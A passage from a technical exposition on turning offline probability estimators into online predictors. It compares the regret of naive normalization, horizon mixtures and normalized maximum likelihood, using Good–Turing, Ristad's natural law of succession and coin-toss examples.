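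The Part factors reduce the total regret only slightly when n is large. Their product along a sequence telescopes to 1/Part(n), which lowers the regret by ln Part(n), or about 2.57√n for large n. With ten or more symbols available, the unadjusted normalizers along 1223334444 multiply to 507.6, and Part(10) is 42, so the estimator gives this sequence about 12 times as much probability as the predictor does. The regret is still modest at n = 10, but ln Part(n) shrinks relative to n ln 2 as n grows.

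With a finite alphabet, the counts can't keep filling new levels, but Hutter shows that the regret is still linear. For any alphabet of at least three symbols, he gives a lower bound of 0.43n − O(√n), using the sequence that starts with 12 and then repeats 132. The constant appears to rest on an arithmetic slip. In Hutter's proof, the normalizers cycle towards 5/3, 5/3 and 4/3. But after pasts such as 1213, with counts 2, 1 and 1, the formula gives 7/5, and the values after such pasts tend to 1 along the sequence. The sequence therefore yields only (n/3) ln(20/9), or about 0.27n.

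Other sequences give larger regret. Starting with 112 and then repeating 123 keeps the three counts distinct, so the normalizers approach a repeating cycle of 5/3, 4/3 and 4/3, and the regret is about 0.36n. With four symbols, 111223 followed by repetitions of 1234 gives about 0.44n. Linear growth therefore holds for three or more symbols, and the constant 0.43 holds for four or more.

This linear regret comes from naive normalization rather than from the estimator, because a mixture over horizons converts any offline estimator into an online predictor with logarithmic extra regret.

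### Why Good–Turing works in practice

Good–Turing estimation has nonetheless been a standard tool for decades, especially in language modelling, partly because few people use it in its raw form. Orlitsky and Suresh note in *Competitive Distribution Estimation* that the basic formula gives probability zero to any symbol that makes up at least half of the sample, because no other symbol appears exactly one more time than it does. Ristad adds that the formula can rank a frequent symbol below a rarer one. The usual remedy is to apply Good–Turing only to rare symbols and use observed frequencies for common ones.

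Orlitsky and Suresh analyse such a rule. It uses the same f_{r+1} + 1 as the triple uniform estimator, but only when a symbol's count r is no larger than f_{r+1}, the number of symbols with count r+1. Otherwise the symbol gets a probability proportional to r. On 1223334444…, every symbol seen three or more times would get this second kind of probability, so the double counting that drives N towards 2 would largely disappear.

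They also judge the estimator by a different standard, comparing it on independent draws from one fixed distribution with an estimator that knows the full list of probabilities in advance but not which symbol has which. After about n draws, a Good–Turing rule with a switch of this kind has an expected log loss on the next symbol at most (3 + o(1))/n^(1/3) nats above that comparator's, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. The bound does not depend on alphabet size. Adding 3/t^(1/3) over n successive forecasts gives about 4.5 n^(2/3), which grows more slowly than n, so the average excess goes to zero. In their simulations, with 10,000 symbols and six distributions, the rule did about as well as the best estimator that knows the true distribution but must treat symbols with equal counts alike.

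Such a result doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, because R_n depends only on the worst sequence, and independent draws from a fixed distribution are very unlikely to look like 1223334444…. In ordinary text, many words share each of the low counts, so the added 1 barely matters for them. The most common words have counts far apart, so the Good–Turing term vanishes for them and the added 1 gives a sensible frequency. Most of the text is therefore counted about once rather than twice, so N stays much closer to 1 than in the worst case.

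The two standards do give different results when the task is to assign a probability to a whole sequence, where small errors that are harmless in a single forecast can add up. In *Probability Estimation in the Rare-Events Regime*, Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni consider samples whose length is comparable to the size of the alphabet, as with words in a text. They show that Good–Turing is not a consistent estimator of the sequence's probability in this setting, because its estimate does not converge to the right answer as the sample and the alphabet grow together. They then construct a consistent estimator.

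Smoothing accounts for much of the remaining success. The values f_1, f_2, f_3, … are jagged in any real sample, so practitioners replace them with a smoother curve before taking ratios. *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* describes a simple version that performs well on a range of language data. A related method, absolute discounting, subtracts a constant from each positive count and gives the freed probability to unseen symbols. *The power of absolute discounting*, by Falahatgar, Ohannessian and colleagues, shows that this method is closely related to Good–Turing and shares its guarantees against well-informed comparators. Hutter describes the added 1 in his formula as a kind of smoothing, but an insufficient one.

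Later work supports that judgement under the statistical standard too. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) prove that the version with the added 1 and a fixed cutoff between rare and common symbols falls short of the best possible guarantee, wherever the cutoff lies. For large alphabets, its worst-case excess loss over the informed comparator is at least of order 1/√(n log n), whereas the best achievable rate is n^(−2/3) up to logarithmic factors. Their alternative uses maximum likelihood to fit a distribution of symbol frequencies to all the counts. For a symbol seen r times, it predicts the average frequency of such symbols under the fitted distribution. Its formula is Good–Turing's with fitted values in place of the raw f_r. The method reaches the best rate up to logarithmic factors, and it consistently beat Good–Turing in tests on English text and US Census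 data.

None of these results bounds R_n for the triple uniform estimator. The closest result Hutter cites is in Santhanam's 2006 thesis, which smooths the original Good–Turing rule so that its worst-case loss over a whole sequence grows only like n^(2/3). But the comparator is a code for independent draws, not the triple uniform estimator. Hutter left open whether a fast predictor of the Good–Turing form, with a better smoothing function, could reduce R_n to logarithmic growth.

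### Ristad's estimator

Eric Ristad's estimator also comes from counting and is not time-consistent, but normalization hardly affects it. He began by observing that real sequences tend to use only part of their alphabet. The King James Bible contains 66 distinct characters, although a byte can take 256 values, and most English speakers use fewer than 20,000 of the more than one million word forms in a large dictionary. Laplace's rule reserves probability for every symbol that has not yet appeared, so it wastes a lot of probability when the alphabet is large.

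Ristad's quadruple uniform estimator makes four equal divisions in turn. Let v be the number of distinct symbols in the sequence.

1. All possible values of v, from 1 to the smaller of n and d, are equally probable.
2. Given v, so are all sets of v symbols.
3. Given the set, so are all lists of positive counts that add up to n.
4. Given the counts, so are all orderings.

The third step has (n−1)! / ((v−1)! (n−v)!) possible lists of counts, because each of the v symbols must occur at least once.

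Runs of a repeated symbol show why the estimator is not time-consistent. With a binary alphabet and n of at least 2, a run of n zeros has probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, because v = 1 has probability 1/2 and the two symbols are then equally probable. A run of n+1 zeros also has probability 1/4. Time-consistency would therefore require a run of n zeros followed by a 1 to have probability zero, but the estimator gives it 1/(2n(n+1)). Together, the two extensions are more probable than the run itself by a factor of N = 1 + 2/(n(n+1)).

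The general calculation works in the same way. While some symbols remain unseen, and once n is at least d, the ratios are

- (n_i+1)(n−v+1) / (n(n+1)) for a symbol seen n_i times, and
- v(v+1) / (n(n+1)) for all the unseen symbols together.

Adding n_i + 1 over the v seen symbols gives n + v, so the first group contributes (n+v)(n−v+1) / (n(n+1)) in total. Expanding and adding the second group gives

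N = 1 + 2v / (n(n+1))

For n smaller than d, an additional factor n/(n+1) lowers N. Once all d symbols have appeared, N is at most 1. Since v can't exceed n, N is never above 1 + 2/(n+1).

Here the position-by-position bound does its job. Hutter adds up the logarithms and finds

R_n ≤ ln(1 + 2/2) + ln(1 + 2/3) + … + ln(1 + 2/n) ≤ 2 ln n

For a fixed alphabet of d symbols, the regret is smaller still. At most d distinct symbols can appear, so the excess of N over 1 shrinks like 1/n² and its sum converges. On a binary run, the worst case for two symbols, the total regret approaches 0.93 nats. For the 256 byte values, keeping the factor n/(n+1) in the early steps gives a bound of about 5.8 nats, or 8.3 bits, for a file of any length.

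Ristad calls the resulting predictor the natural law of succession. While unseen symbols remain, it gives them a total probability of v(v+1) / (n² + n + 2v), which falls with the square of n and does not depend on the size of the alphabet. After 1,826,213 sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about one in 1.8 million that the sun will fail to rise the next day. Ristad's rule gives about the same probability after only 1,911 sunrises, because the offline estimator gives an unbroken run the same probability, 1/4, however long it lasts.

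Ristad tested the rule on the Calgary corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compressors, totaling about 3.25 million bytes. He measured how many bytes each method needed beyond the empirical entropy, the code length achievable if the decoder knew each file's final symbol frequencies in advance. Over the whole corpus, the natural law needed 2,089 extra bytes and Laplace's rule needed 4,350. Adding 1/2 to each count instead of 1 needed 2,992, and the best of four rules then popular in data compression needed 2,505. Given the bound of 8.3 bits, the conversion from offline to online can account for little more than one of these extra bytes per file.

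The natural law did badly on one file, a black-and-white image whose first 52,422 bytes contain only three distinct values. The law had assigned extremely low probability to the other 156 values by the time they appeared. It needed 216 extra bytes for this file, while one of the four compression rules needed 102. This failure, too, comes from the offline estimator, which puts a lot of probability on a small set of symbols. Small extra regret guarantees only that an online predictor stays close to its estimator, even when the estimator does badly.

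### What makes normalization safe

An estimator's quality at each length is a poor guide to how well normalization will work. The three cases above differ in how fast the estimates at neighbouring lengths become consistent with each other. In Ristad's estimator, extending the horizon from n to n+1 raises the probability of a past sequence by a factor of at most 1 + 2/(n+1), and the sum of these corrections grows only logarithmically. In the triple uniform estimator, the same extension can nearly double the probability of a past sequence at any length, and this can happen at every step of a single sequence.

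A large normalizer does not reliably indicate large regret, because later normalizers may offset it. With the alternating coins, N reaches 2^99 on a run of 100 ones, yet the regret is 50 bits, not thousands. The regret depends on the sum of ln N along a single sequence, which can be hard to bound for a new estimator. Hutter lists general methods for bounding this sum among his open problems.

Normalizing a semimeasure never increases its log loss. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution over sequences, except that the extensions of a sequence may receive less than its full probability. If q is a semimeasure, then N ≤ 1 after every past, so dividing by N never lowers the prediction for any symbol, and the normalized predictor gives every sequence at least as much probability as q does. If a semimeasure gives 0.45 to each of two next symbols and leaves 0.1 unassigned, normalization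 raises both to 0.5 and reduces the loss by ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105 nats whichever symbol comes next. An inconsistent offline estimator can't have N ≤ 1 everywhere, because its probabilities sum to 1 at every length and so N must average 1, whereas the total probability that a semimeasure assigns may shrink as the sequences get longer.

The logarithmic bound for Ristad's estimator follows from this fact. Multiply q_n by the weight 6/((n+1)(n+2)), which equals 1 at n = 1. From length n to length n+1, the weight shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2/(n+1), exactly enough to offset the largest possible N, so the weighted probabilities form a semimeasure. The weight is the same for all next symbols and cancels from the predictions. Normalizing the semimeasure therefore gives the same predictor as before, whose probability for any sequence is at least the weight times q_n. Hence

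R_n ≤ ln( (n+1)(n+2)/6 )

At n = 100 this is 7.4 nats, compared with 9.2 for 2 ln n. The same argument works for any estimator that becomes a semimeasure when multiplied by a slowly shrinking weight. It also explains why Solomonoff could normalize his universal mixture, which is a semimeasure, without increasing its log loss on any sequence.

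## Mixing over horizons: a logarithmic bound for every offline estimator

Naive normalization fails when disagreements between neighbouring lengths accumulate along a sequence. Hutter also describes a conversion that builds one online predictor for each horizon and averages them, without comparing neighbouring lengths. Its extra regret grows at most logarithmically, whatever the offline estimator.

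The building block is the benchmark q̄_s, which has zero extra regret at one chosen length s. It extends q_s by marginalizing it below length s and following an arbitrary online rule Q, such as the uniform one, beyond length s.

### Letting the horizon go to infinity

Since q̄_s is exact only at length s, one might try using the limit of q̄_s as s → ∞. This limit would not depend on the rule Q, because s eventually exceeds the length of any finite sequence.

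For the alternating coins, the limit does not exist. The extension q̄_s assigns probability 2/3 to a first symbol of 1 when s is even and 1/3 when s is odd, so the values never converge. The same happens for every sequence except those with equally many zeros and ones, which have the same probability under both coins.

Even when the limit exists, it can be a bad predictor. Hutter's template is an estimator that treats the first half of the data badly and the second half well. For example, q_n could assign uniform probabilities to the first ⌊n/2⌋ binary symbols and probability 1 to a 1 at every later position. For any fixed n, once s is at least 2n, the first n symbols all lie in the first half, where q_s is uniform, so the limit as s grows is the uniform predictor. On a sequence of n ones, q_n has probability 2^(−⌊n/2⌋) and the limit has 2^(−n), so the limit's extra regret is half a bit per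 symbol, or 50 bits at n = 100.

The limit does work for NML on coin flips. After a first 0, the NML forecaster's probability for another 0 falls from 0.800 with horizon 2 towards 0.750 as the horizon grows, and in general the predictions approach the smoothed rule (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). The extra regret of that rule over NML stays below (1/2) ln 2, or 0.35 nats, at every length. But a forecaster cannot tell in advance from the construction whether the limit will behave this well, and Hutter notes that the limit may exist but be impossible to compute.

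### The mixture and its one-line proof

Instead of betting on one horizon, a forecaster can give every horizon a positive weight w_s, with weights that sum to 1:

q̃(x_1…x_n) = w_0 q̄_0(x_1…x_n) + w_1 q̄_1(x_1…x_n) + w_2 q̄_2(x_1…x_n) + …

(The first component, q̄_0, just follows Q from the start.) Every q̄_s is time-consistent and the weights do not depend on n, so the mixture is time-consistent too. At length n, one of its components is exactly right. Dropping all the others gives

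q̃(x_1…x_n) ≥ w_n q̄_n(x_1…x_n) = w_n q_n(x_1…x_n), and hence R_n ≤ ln(1/w_n).

This completes the proof, which requires no assumptions about how the distributions q_n relate to each other, how well they fit any data, how large the alphabet is, or which rule Q continues them.

Hutter's example weights are w_s = 1/((s+1)(s+2)), which equals 1/(s+1) − 1/(s+2), so the sum telescopes to 1. They give

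R_n ≤ ln((n+1)(n+2)) ≤ 2 ln(n+2)

At n = 100 this is 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits.

The forecaster never has to choose a horizon, because the mixture's forecast for the next symbol averages the forecasts of all the q̄_s, with weights that change with the data. After a past x, horizon s has weight w_s q̄_s(x)/q̃(x), so a horizon counts for more if q̄_s(x) is high. Suppose the estimator is again the one with the certain second half, and 50 arbitrary bits are followed by a run of ones. Each new 1 doubles the weight of horizons already in their second half relative to those still in their first. A 0 would reduce the weight of horizons in their second half to zero.

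The bound is often loose, because components other than the nth also contribute probability. The horizons from n onwards have a total weight of 1/(n+1), much more than w_n alone. With the alternating coins, about half of that weight is on horizons that use the same coin as length n. The mixture's extra regret at n = 100 is then at most 7.7 bits, compared with 50 for naive normalization.

Hutter takes the construction from Santhanam's (2006) doctoral thesis on data compression, *Probability estimation and compression involving large alphabets*. Santhanam's theorem covers NML for a class of models and gives an online predictor whose regret against the class exceeds NML's by at most 2 log₂ n + log₂(π²/6) bits at every length n. The component for length s has weight 6/(π²s²) and is extended beyond s by repeating one fixed symbol. The proof doesn't depend on the components coming from NML, so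 Hutter could state the result for any offline estimator.

The regret the mixture adds matters most when the offline estimator's own regret is small. For coins, NML's regret against the class is only about 3.7 bits at n = 100. Santhanam's bound adds 14.0, for a total of 17.7, which is a far weaker guarantee than the 6.7 bits of Laplace's rule. For richer classes, the addition is relatively small. Santhanam also studies the pattern of a sequence, which replaces each symbol by its order of first appearance, so that "abracadabra" becomes 12314151231. If the symbols are independent draws from an unknown distribution over any alphabet, even an infinite one, the best offline code for the pattern has a regret of at most 3.7√n bits. At n = 10,000 that bound is 370 bits, and the mixture adds 27.

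### Choosing the weights

The bound ln(1/w_n) suggests making the weights shrink as slowly as possible. They must still sum to at most 1, which rules out weights proportional to 1/n, because the sum of 1/n diverges. One can come close, though. For n ≥ 1, let

w_n = 1/(1 + log₂ n) − 1/(1 + log₂(n+1))

The sum of these weights also telescopes to 1, and for large n they are roughly 1/(n ln 2 · (1 + log₂ n)²). The regret bound is then ln n + 2 ln ln n plus a constant, so its leading term is half of what Hutter's weights give. However, the bound is slightly worse than Hutter's at n = 10 and only 1.3 bits better at n = 100.

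Hutter suggests a much sparser choice for estimators that are nearly time-consistent, with weights on the powers of two only: w = 1/((k+1)(k+2)) for s = 2^k and zero for all other horizons. Most lengths n then have no component of their own and must rely on another one. Let h be the smallest power of two that is at least n, and suppose that for some constant c

q̄_h(x) ≥ q_n(x)/c for every sequence x of length n

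In words, extending the horizon from n to h, which less than doubles it, never lowers the probability of a sequence by more than a factor of c. The component q̄_h then does the work of the missing q̄_n, and

R_n ≤ ln c + ln((k+1)(k+2)), where k = log₂ h

If c stays bounded, this grows only like 2 ln ln n.

| Weights | Bound in bits, n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/(π²n²) | 14.0 | 27.3 | 40.6 |
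| 1/((n+1)(n+2)) | 13.3 | 26.6 | 39.9 |
| 1/(1+log₂ n) − 1/(1+log₂(n+1)) | 12.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |
| Powers of two only | 6.2 + log₂ c | 7.9 + log₂ c | 8.9 + log₂ c |

NML for coins meets the condition. For any sequence x of length n, consider the coin that fits x best. Its probabilities for all continuations of x to length h add up to its probability for x, and refitting the coin to each continuation never lowers them. After normalization, q̄_h(x) is therefore at least C_n/C_h times NML's probability for x at length n, so c is at most C_h/C_n. For n = 100 and h = 128, this ratio is about 1.12, and the bound is 6.3 bits instead of 13.3. The same argument works for any class of time-consistent models with finite constants C_n, as long as C_n does not grow much when the length doubles.

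The alternating coins do not meet this condition. Every power of two except 1 is even, so almost all of the sparse mixture's components use the coin that shows 1 with probability 2/3. The estimator uses the other coin at odd lengths. On a sequence of 101 zeros, with a uniform continuation, the sparse mixture's extra regret is about 42 bits. A forecaster who knows nothing about the estimator should therefore keep some weight on every horizon.

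Santhanam also uses powers of two, but switches between horizons instead of mixing over them. To predict the nth symbol of a pattern, the predictor uses the offline distribution for the smallest power of two that is at least n, and it moves to the next power when that horizon runs out. The bound for this scheme is 4.8 times the bound for the best offline code, or about 1,790 bits at n = 10,000, where the mixture's guarantee is about 397. The factor comes from adding up the offline bounds for all the horizons used so far, whereas the mixture adds only one penalty for not knowing the horizon. The bound for switching still grows as √n.

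### What happens after the horizon

Although the bound does not depend on Q, the mixture's actual performance does. Hutter points out that naive ratios, normalization and the limit all return a time-consistent estimator unchanged, but the mixture in general does not. Suppose the estimator is certain of an endless run of zeros, which is already a valid online prediction. With a uniform continuation, every component whose horizon has passed gives the next 0 only probability 1/2. After 100 zeros the mixture has lost about 6.6 bits, whereas the estimator used directly would have lost none.

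One remedy is to use the naively normalized predictor as Q. If the estimator is time-consistent, all the q̄_s are then the same distribution, and so is their mixture. Another is to average the horizon mixture and the normalized predictor with weight 1/2 each. At any length, this average loses at most one bit more than the better of the two. For Ristad's estimator on files of bytes, normalization loses at most 5.8 nats, so the average loses at most 6.5 nats at every length. For the triple uniform estimator, normalization can lose nearly a bit per symbol, but the average keeps the logarithmic guarantee.

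Hutter's own variation is to have no continuation at all, so that q̄_s gives probability zero to every sequence longer than s. Horizons then leave the mixture as they expire. With Hutter's weights, the total probability of all sequences of length n shrinks to 1/(n+1), so the mixture is only a semimeasure. The bound survives because its proof needs only the nth component, which is still present at length n. Normalizing a semimeasure never increases its log loss, so normalization then turns the mixture into a proper online predictor under the same bound. If the estimator is time-consistent, the expired horizons remove the same fraction from every sequence, normalization puts it back, and the result is the original estimator. (If all the remaining horizons give the past probability zero, the forecaster can predict anything.)

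None of these changes makes the mixture practical, since every horizon beyond the present requires a sum over a vast number of continuations.

### Why no constant bound is possible

Hutter left open whether logarithmic regret is the best possible guarantee for all estimators, or whether some conversion could keep R_n below a constant. An elementary argument shows that no conversion can do this for every estimator. The argument does not seem to have been published as an answer to Hutter's question, but it is close enough to standard facts about codes that others may well have noticed it.

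Let q_n put all its probability on a single sequence, n−1 zeros followed by a one:

1, 01, 001, 0001, …

None of these sequences is the beginning of another. An infinite sequence can start with at most one of them, because its first 1 has only one position. For any online predictor q̃, the events "the data start with 1", "the data start with 01" and so on are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. Since q_n gives its own sequence probability 1, the extra regret at length n is minus the logarithm of what q̃ gives that sequence. Hence

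e^(−R_1) + e^(−R_2) + e^(−R_3) + … ≤ 1

R_n cannot stay below any constant C, because every term would then be at least e^(−C) and the sum would be infinite. At most e^C lengths can have R_n ≤ C, so no online predictor stays within 3 bits of this estimator at more than eight lengths. R_n also exceeds ln n at infinitely many lengths, because otherwise all terms from some point on would be at least 1/n and the sum would diverge.

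With R_n in bits, the inequality is the Kraft inequality, with R_n in place of the length of a codeword for n. The offline estimator gets the position of the first 1 from its horizon, whereas an online predictor has to spread a total probability of 1 over all possible positions.

The lower bound holds at infinitely many lengths, but it cannot be strengthened to hold at every length. Hutter suggested a lower bound in which, for some estimator, every online predictor has R_n ≥ ln n. This fails because, for any length s, the extension q̄_s has zero extra regret at s. Requiring the bound only for large n does not help, because for any estimator the mixture over powers of two has an extra regret of at most ln((k+1)(k+2)) at n = 2^k, which is below ln n for k ≥ 6. Putting the weights on an even sparser set of lengths makes the regret at those lengths grow as slowly as one likes, although for the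 estimator above it can't stay bounded on any infinite set of lengths.

The inequality and the mixture together give an exact criterion for which regret bounds are achievable. Let r_1, r_2, r_3, … be regret bounds, one for each length. Some conversion achieves R_n ≤ r_n at all lengths for every offline estimator if and only if the sum of e^(−r_n) is at most 1. If the sum is at most 1, a mixture with weights w_n = e^(−r_n) achieves the bounds, with any leftover weight going to q̄_0. If the sum is larger than 1, every online predictor exceeds at least one of the bounds on the estimator above. So ln n + 2 ln ln n plus a suitable constant is achievable, but ln n + ln ln n plus a constant is not. Any bounds that a method guarantees for all estimators can also be guaranteed by a horizon mixture with well-chosen weights.

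The estimator in this argument is artificial, but the argument also works with a less certain one. If q_n gives its special sequence probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly, the sum of e^(−R_n) is at most 2 instead of 1, and the same growth follows. The argument does require estimators for different lengths to favour incompatible events, each with a probability above some fixed positive level.

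Many standard estimators don't do this, and their regret can be much smaller. When the estimator is NML for coins, naive normalization keeps the regret below 0.39 nats at every length. The regret cannot tend to 0, however. A predictor is called *asymptotically minimax* if its worst-case regret against a class approaches NML's as n grows, which is equivalent to R_n → 0. *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret by Horizon-Dependent and Horizon-Independent Strategies* proves that no horizon-independent predictor is asymptotically minimax for independent draws from a finite alphabet with unknown probabilities, the class that includes coins.

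## Logarithmic bounds for classes of models

Forecasters usually value NML for the class of models it is built from. A forecaster who wants to do as well as the best coin in hindsight can measure regret against that coin, without starting from an offline estimator. For many classes, some online predictor keeps this regret logarithmic in n, and for a finite class a mixture keeps it below a constant.

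### Countable classes

Let ν_1, ν_2, … be a countable class of online predictors, with positive weights w_1, w_2, … that sum to 1. Their mixture is

ξ(x) = w_1 ν_1(x) + w_2 ν_2(x) + …

Like any mixture, ξ dominates each of its components, with the component's weight as the constant. Hence

ln( ν_i(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w_i) for every model i and every sequence x of any length.

With N equally weighted models, the bound is ln N. A forecaster who mixes a thousand weather services this way has a total log loss at most 6.9 nats higher than the best service's, however long the forecasts run. Hutter states the bound for data that one of the models generated, but the proof doesn't need that assumption.

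As in the mixture over horizons, the weights shift towards the components that have predicted the data well. They follow Bayes' rule, with the w_i as prior probabilities.

For some classes of N models, no predictor can guarantee regret below ln N. Suppose that each model assigns probability 1 to a different sequence of length n. Any predictor's probabilities for these N sequences sum to at most 1, so it assigns at least one of them a probability of at most 1/N, and its regret on that sequence is at least ln N.

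### Half a logarithm per parameter

The class of all coins is uncountable, so a forecaster can't give every coin a positive weight. It can instead mix over a finite grid of coins, but it must then decide how fine the grid needs to be.

Suppose that a fraction p of the n tosses are ones. A coin with bias θ then loses n · D(p‖θ) nats to the best coin, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for a single toss. For θ close to p, this is about n(θ − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), or 2n(θ − p)² when p is near 1/2. An error of 1/(2√n) in the bias therefore costs half a nat, however long the sequence. A grid with spacing 1/√n has about √n coins, and the mixture over them has a regret of about

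ln √n + 1/2 = (1/2) ln n + 1/2

A finer grid could save at most the half nat, and with a much coarser one the extra loss would grow with n. The data determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so the forecaster doesn't have to distinguish between coins closer together than that. The data are more informative when the bias is near 0 or 1, so the grid has to be finer there. With ten coins at 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, a run of 100 zeros would add 5.1 nats to the ln 10. Spacing the coins more closely at the ends fixes this and changes only the constant.

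With k parameters, the grid has about (√n)^k points, and the regret is about (k/2) ln n. Grünwald and Roos give this as the standard rate for well-behaved parametric classes, including all exponential families, when the best-fitting parameters stay away from the edges of their range.

A continuous prior density w(θ) makes the grid unnecessary. The mixture is then an integral over all coins, and the coins that contribute most lie in a window around p of width about √(2πp(1 − p)/n). The regret is approximately

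ln( 1 / [ w(p) · √(2πp(1 − p)/n) ] )

This is ln(1/w) again, with the prior probability of a whole window of nearly indistinguishable coins in place of the weight of one model.

### A hundred tosses

Laplace's rule is the mixture with a uniform prior. It gives a sequence with k ones the probability 1/(n+1), divided by the number of orderings. Its regret is therefore exactly

ln(n+1) + ln(the chance that the best-fitting coin shows exactly k ones)

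The second term is never positive and is zero when all the tosses agree, so the worst-case regret is ln(n+1), or 4.6 nats at n = 100.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is the smoothed rule that gives a 1 the probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1) after k ones in n tosses. It is the mixture with the Jeffreys prior, which for coins is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). This prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, where the windows are narrower. In the formula for the regret the two effects cancel, leaving about (1/2) ln(πn/2) for every p away from the ends. The worst case is again a constant sequence, to which the rule gives probability

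1/2 · 3/4 · 5/6 · … · (2n−1)/(2n) ≥ 1/(2√n)

The regret is therefore at most (1/2) ln n + ln 2, which is 3.0 nats at n = 100. The exact value is 2.88. The table gives each method's regret, in nats, against the best coin for sequences of 100 tosses.

| Number of ones | Laplace | Krichevsky–Trofimov | NML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 3.62 | 2.57 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.53 | 2.58 |
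| 50 | 2.08 | 2.53 | 2.58 |

Laplace's rule does better than NML on every sequence with 11 to 89 ones. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule does worse than NML on only two of the 2^100 sequences, the constant ones. A forecaster who expects fairly balanced data might reasonably choose Laplace's rule despite its larger worst-case regret.

Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025) show in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* that regret bounds of this kind also yield confidence sets for the unknown parameter in a broad group of regression models. They start from the classical fact that, with probability at least 95%, an online predictor fixed in advance will never be more than ln 20 = 3.0 nats ahead of the true source. After 50 ones in 100 tosses, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is 2.53 nats behind the best coin, so the true coin is at most 5.53 nats behind the best coin.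 At this confidence level, the true bias is therefore between 0.34 and 0.66. The usual 95% interval, 0.40 to 0.60, is narrower but holds only for a sample size chosen beforehand.

### Shtarkov's theorem

NML's column in the table is constant, which is why NML is optimal. By Shtarkov's theorem, if the constant C_n is finite, NML has a smaller worst-case regret than any other distribution over sequences of length n.

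The proof starts from the fact that NML's regret is ln C_n on every sequence. Any different distribution q also sums to 1, so it must give some sequence less probability than NML does. On that sequence, q's regret is larger than ln C_n.

This comparison includes online predictors, so they can't guarantee regret below ln C_n either. For coins, Grünwald and Roos's expansion gives ln C_n ≈ (1/2) ln(πn/2), so the (1/2) ln n term is unavoidable in the worst case, whether or not the predictor is a mixture.

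C_n can be read as the number of models in the class that n observations can distinguish. For N models that are each certain of a different sequence, C_n equals N. For two coins with biases 0.50 and 0.51, it is about 1.08 at n = 100, because a hundred tosses hardly distinguish them. The smallest regret that can be guaranteed against these two coins is therefore ln 1.08 ≈ 0.08 nats, while the bound for two equally weighted models gives ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For the class of all coins, C_100 is 13.2, so competing with every coin is about as hard as competing with 13 completely distinct models.

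### The price of an unknown horizon

A forecaster who knows in advance that there will be n = 100 outcomes can use normalized maximum likelihood (NML) to guarantee regret of at most 2.58 nats against the best fixed coin bias. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule doesn't require knowing n in advance, and it guarantees at most 2.88 nats, which is 0.30 more.

If the horizon is known but NML's sums take too much computation, a small change in the prior removes most of the gap in worst-case regret. Grünwald and Roos describe a rule that adds 1/2 − ln 2/(2 ln n) to each count instead of 1/2. At n = 100 it adds about 0.425, and its worst-case regret is within 0.07 nats of NML's.

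Sequential NML doesn't use the horizon. At each step it treats the next symbol as the last one, and the probability it gives to symbol a is proportional to m(past a), the highest probability that any model gives to the past followed by a. This is the same as naive normalization of NML. Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Kotłowski and Grünwald that sequential NML is optimal up to a bounded term for general exponential families. Naive normalization therefore doesn't produce the linear regret for these classes that it produces for the triple uniform estimator.

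Because sequential NML looks only one step ahead, the probability it gives a sequence depends on the order of the symbols, which is not true of any model in the class. For example, every coin gives 001 and 010 the same probability, but sequential NML gives them 0.0516 and 0.0500.

Conditional NML deals with classes for which C_n is infinite, such as Gaussians with a known variance and an unknown mean. After a single observation, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred exactly on the observed value. The maximum density is therefore the same for every possible value, and its integral over the real line diverges. Conditional NML leaves the first few observations unpredicted and applies NML to the rest:

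p(rest | start) = m(start, rest) / sum of m(start, y) over all possible continuations y

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. For most classes used in practice, one initial observation is enough. The sum still runs over continuations up to the horizon, so the predictions in general depend on the horizon.

Among one-parameter exponential families, only the Gaussian, the gamma and the Tweedie 3/2 escape this dependence. Bartlett and colleagues proved this by building on a result of Hedayati and Bartlett, that three properties stand or fall together:

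- Conditional NML does not depend on the horizon.
- Sequential NML gives reordered data the same probability.
- Both methods coincide with the mixture based on the Jeffreys prior.

For this to happen, the Jeffreys mixture must have the same regret on every sequence of a given length. Coins don't meet this condition, since the regret in the table ranges from 2.53 to 2.88. Expanding the condition for large n shows that the variance of an observation must be the square, or the 3/2 power, of a linear function of its mean μ.

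The variance is constant for a Gaussian, proportional to μ² for a gamma distribution, and proportional to μ^(3/2) for a Tweedie 3/2 distribution. A coin's variance is μ(1 − μ) and a Poisson distribution's is μ, so neither fits. Symmetry explains why the Gaussian and gamma families have the property. Shifting Gaussian data shifts the best mean by the same amount and changes nothing else, and rescaling gamma data likewise only rescales the best mean. There are "essentially" three families because one-to-one transformations of the data preserve the property, which adds the Pareto, Rayleigh and several other families.

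### Predicting with one model at a time

Averaging over a class of models can be slow, so many forecasters use a plug-in rule, which fits a single model to past data and predicts with it. For discrete data, the fitted model needs smoothing to avoid infinite losses on unseen symbols. For coin tosses, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is both a smoothed plug-in rule and a mixture. This is possible because any probability for the next toss is the bias of some coin in the class.

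In other classes, the plug-in predictor and the mixture have different regret. An example is the class of Gaussians with variance 1 and an unknown mean, when the data are independent draws with variance σ². After t observations, the expected squared error of the sample mean is σ²/t, which adds σ²/(2t) to the plug-in predictor's expected loss on the next observation. Over n observations, its expected excess loss relative to the best mean is therefore about (σ²/2) ln n. The mixture with a flat prior predicts with the same mean but with variance 1 + 1/t, so its expected excess loss on the next observation is (1/2) ln(1 + 1/t) for any σ². This sums to (1/2) ln n.

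If the model's variance is right, the two predictors lose about the same. If the data have variance 4 instead, the plug-in predictor loses four times as much as the mixture, though it does better than the mixture when the data vary less than the model says. Grünwald and Roos report a more general theorem that when the data may come from outside the class, no estimator that always predicts with a member of the class can achieve a regret of (k/2) ln n in general. They also suggest flattening the fitted model slightly as a remedy, much as the mixture widens the Gaussian.

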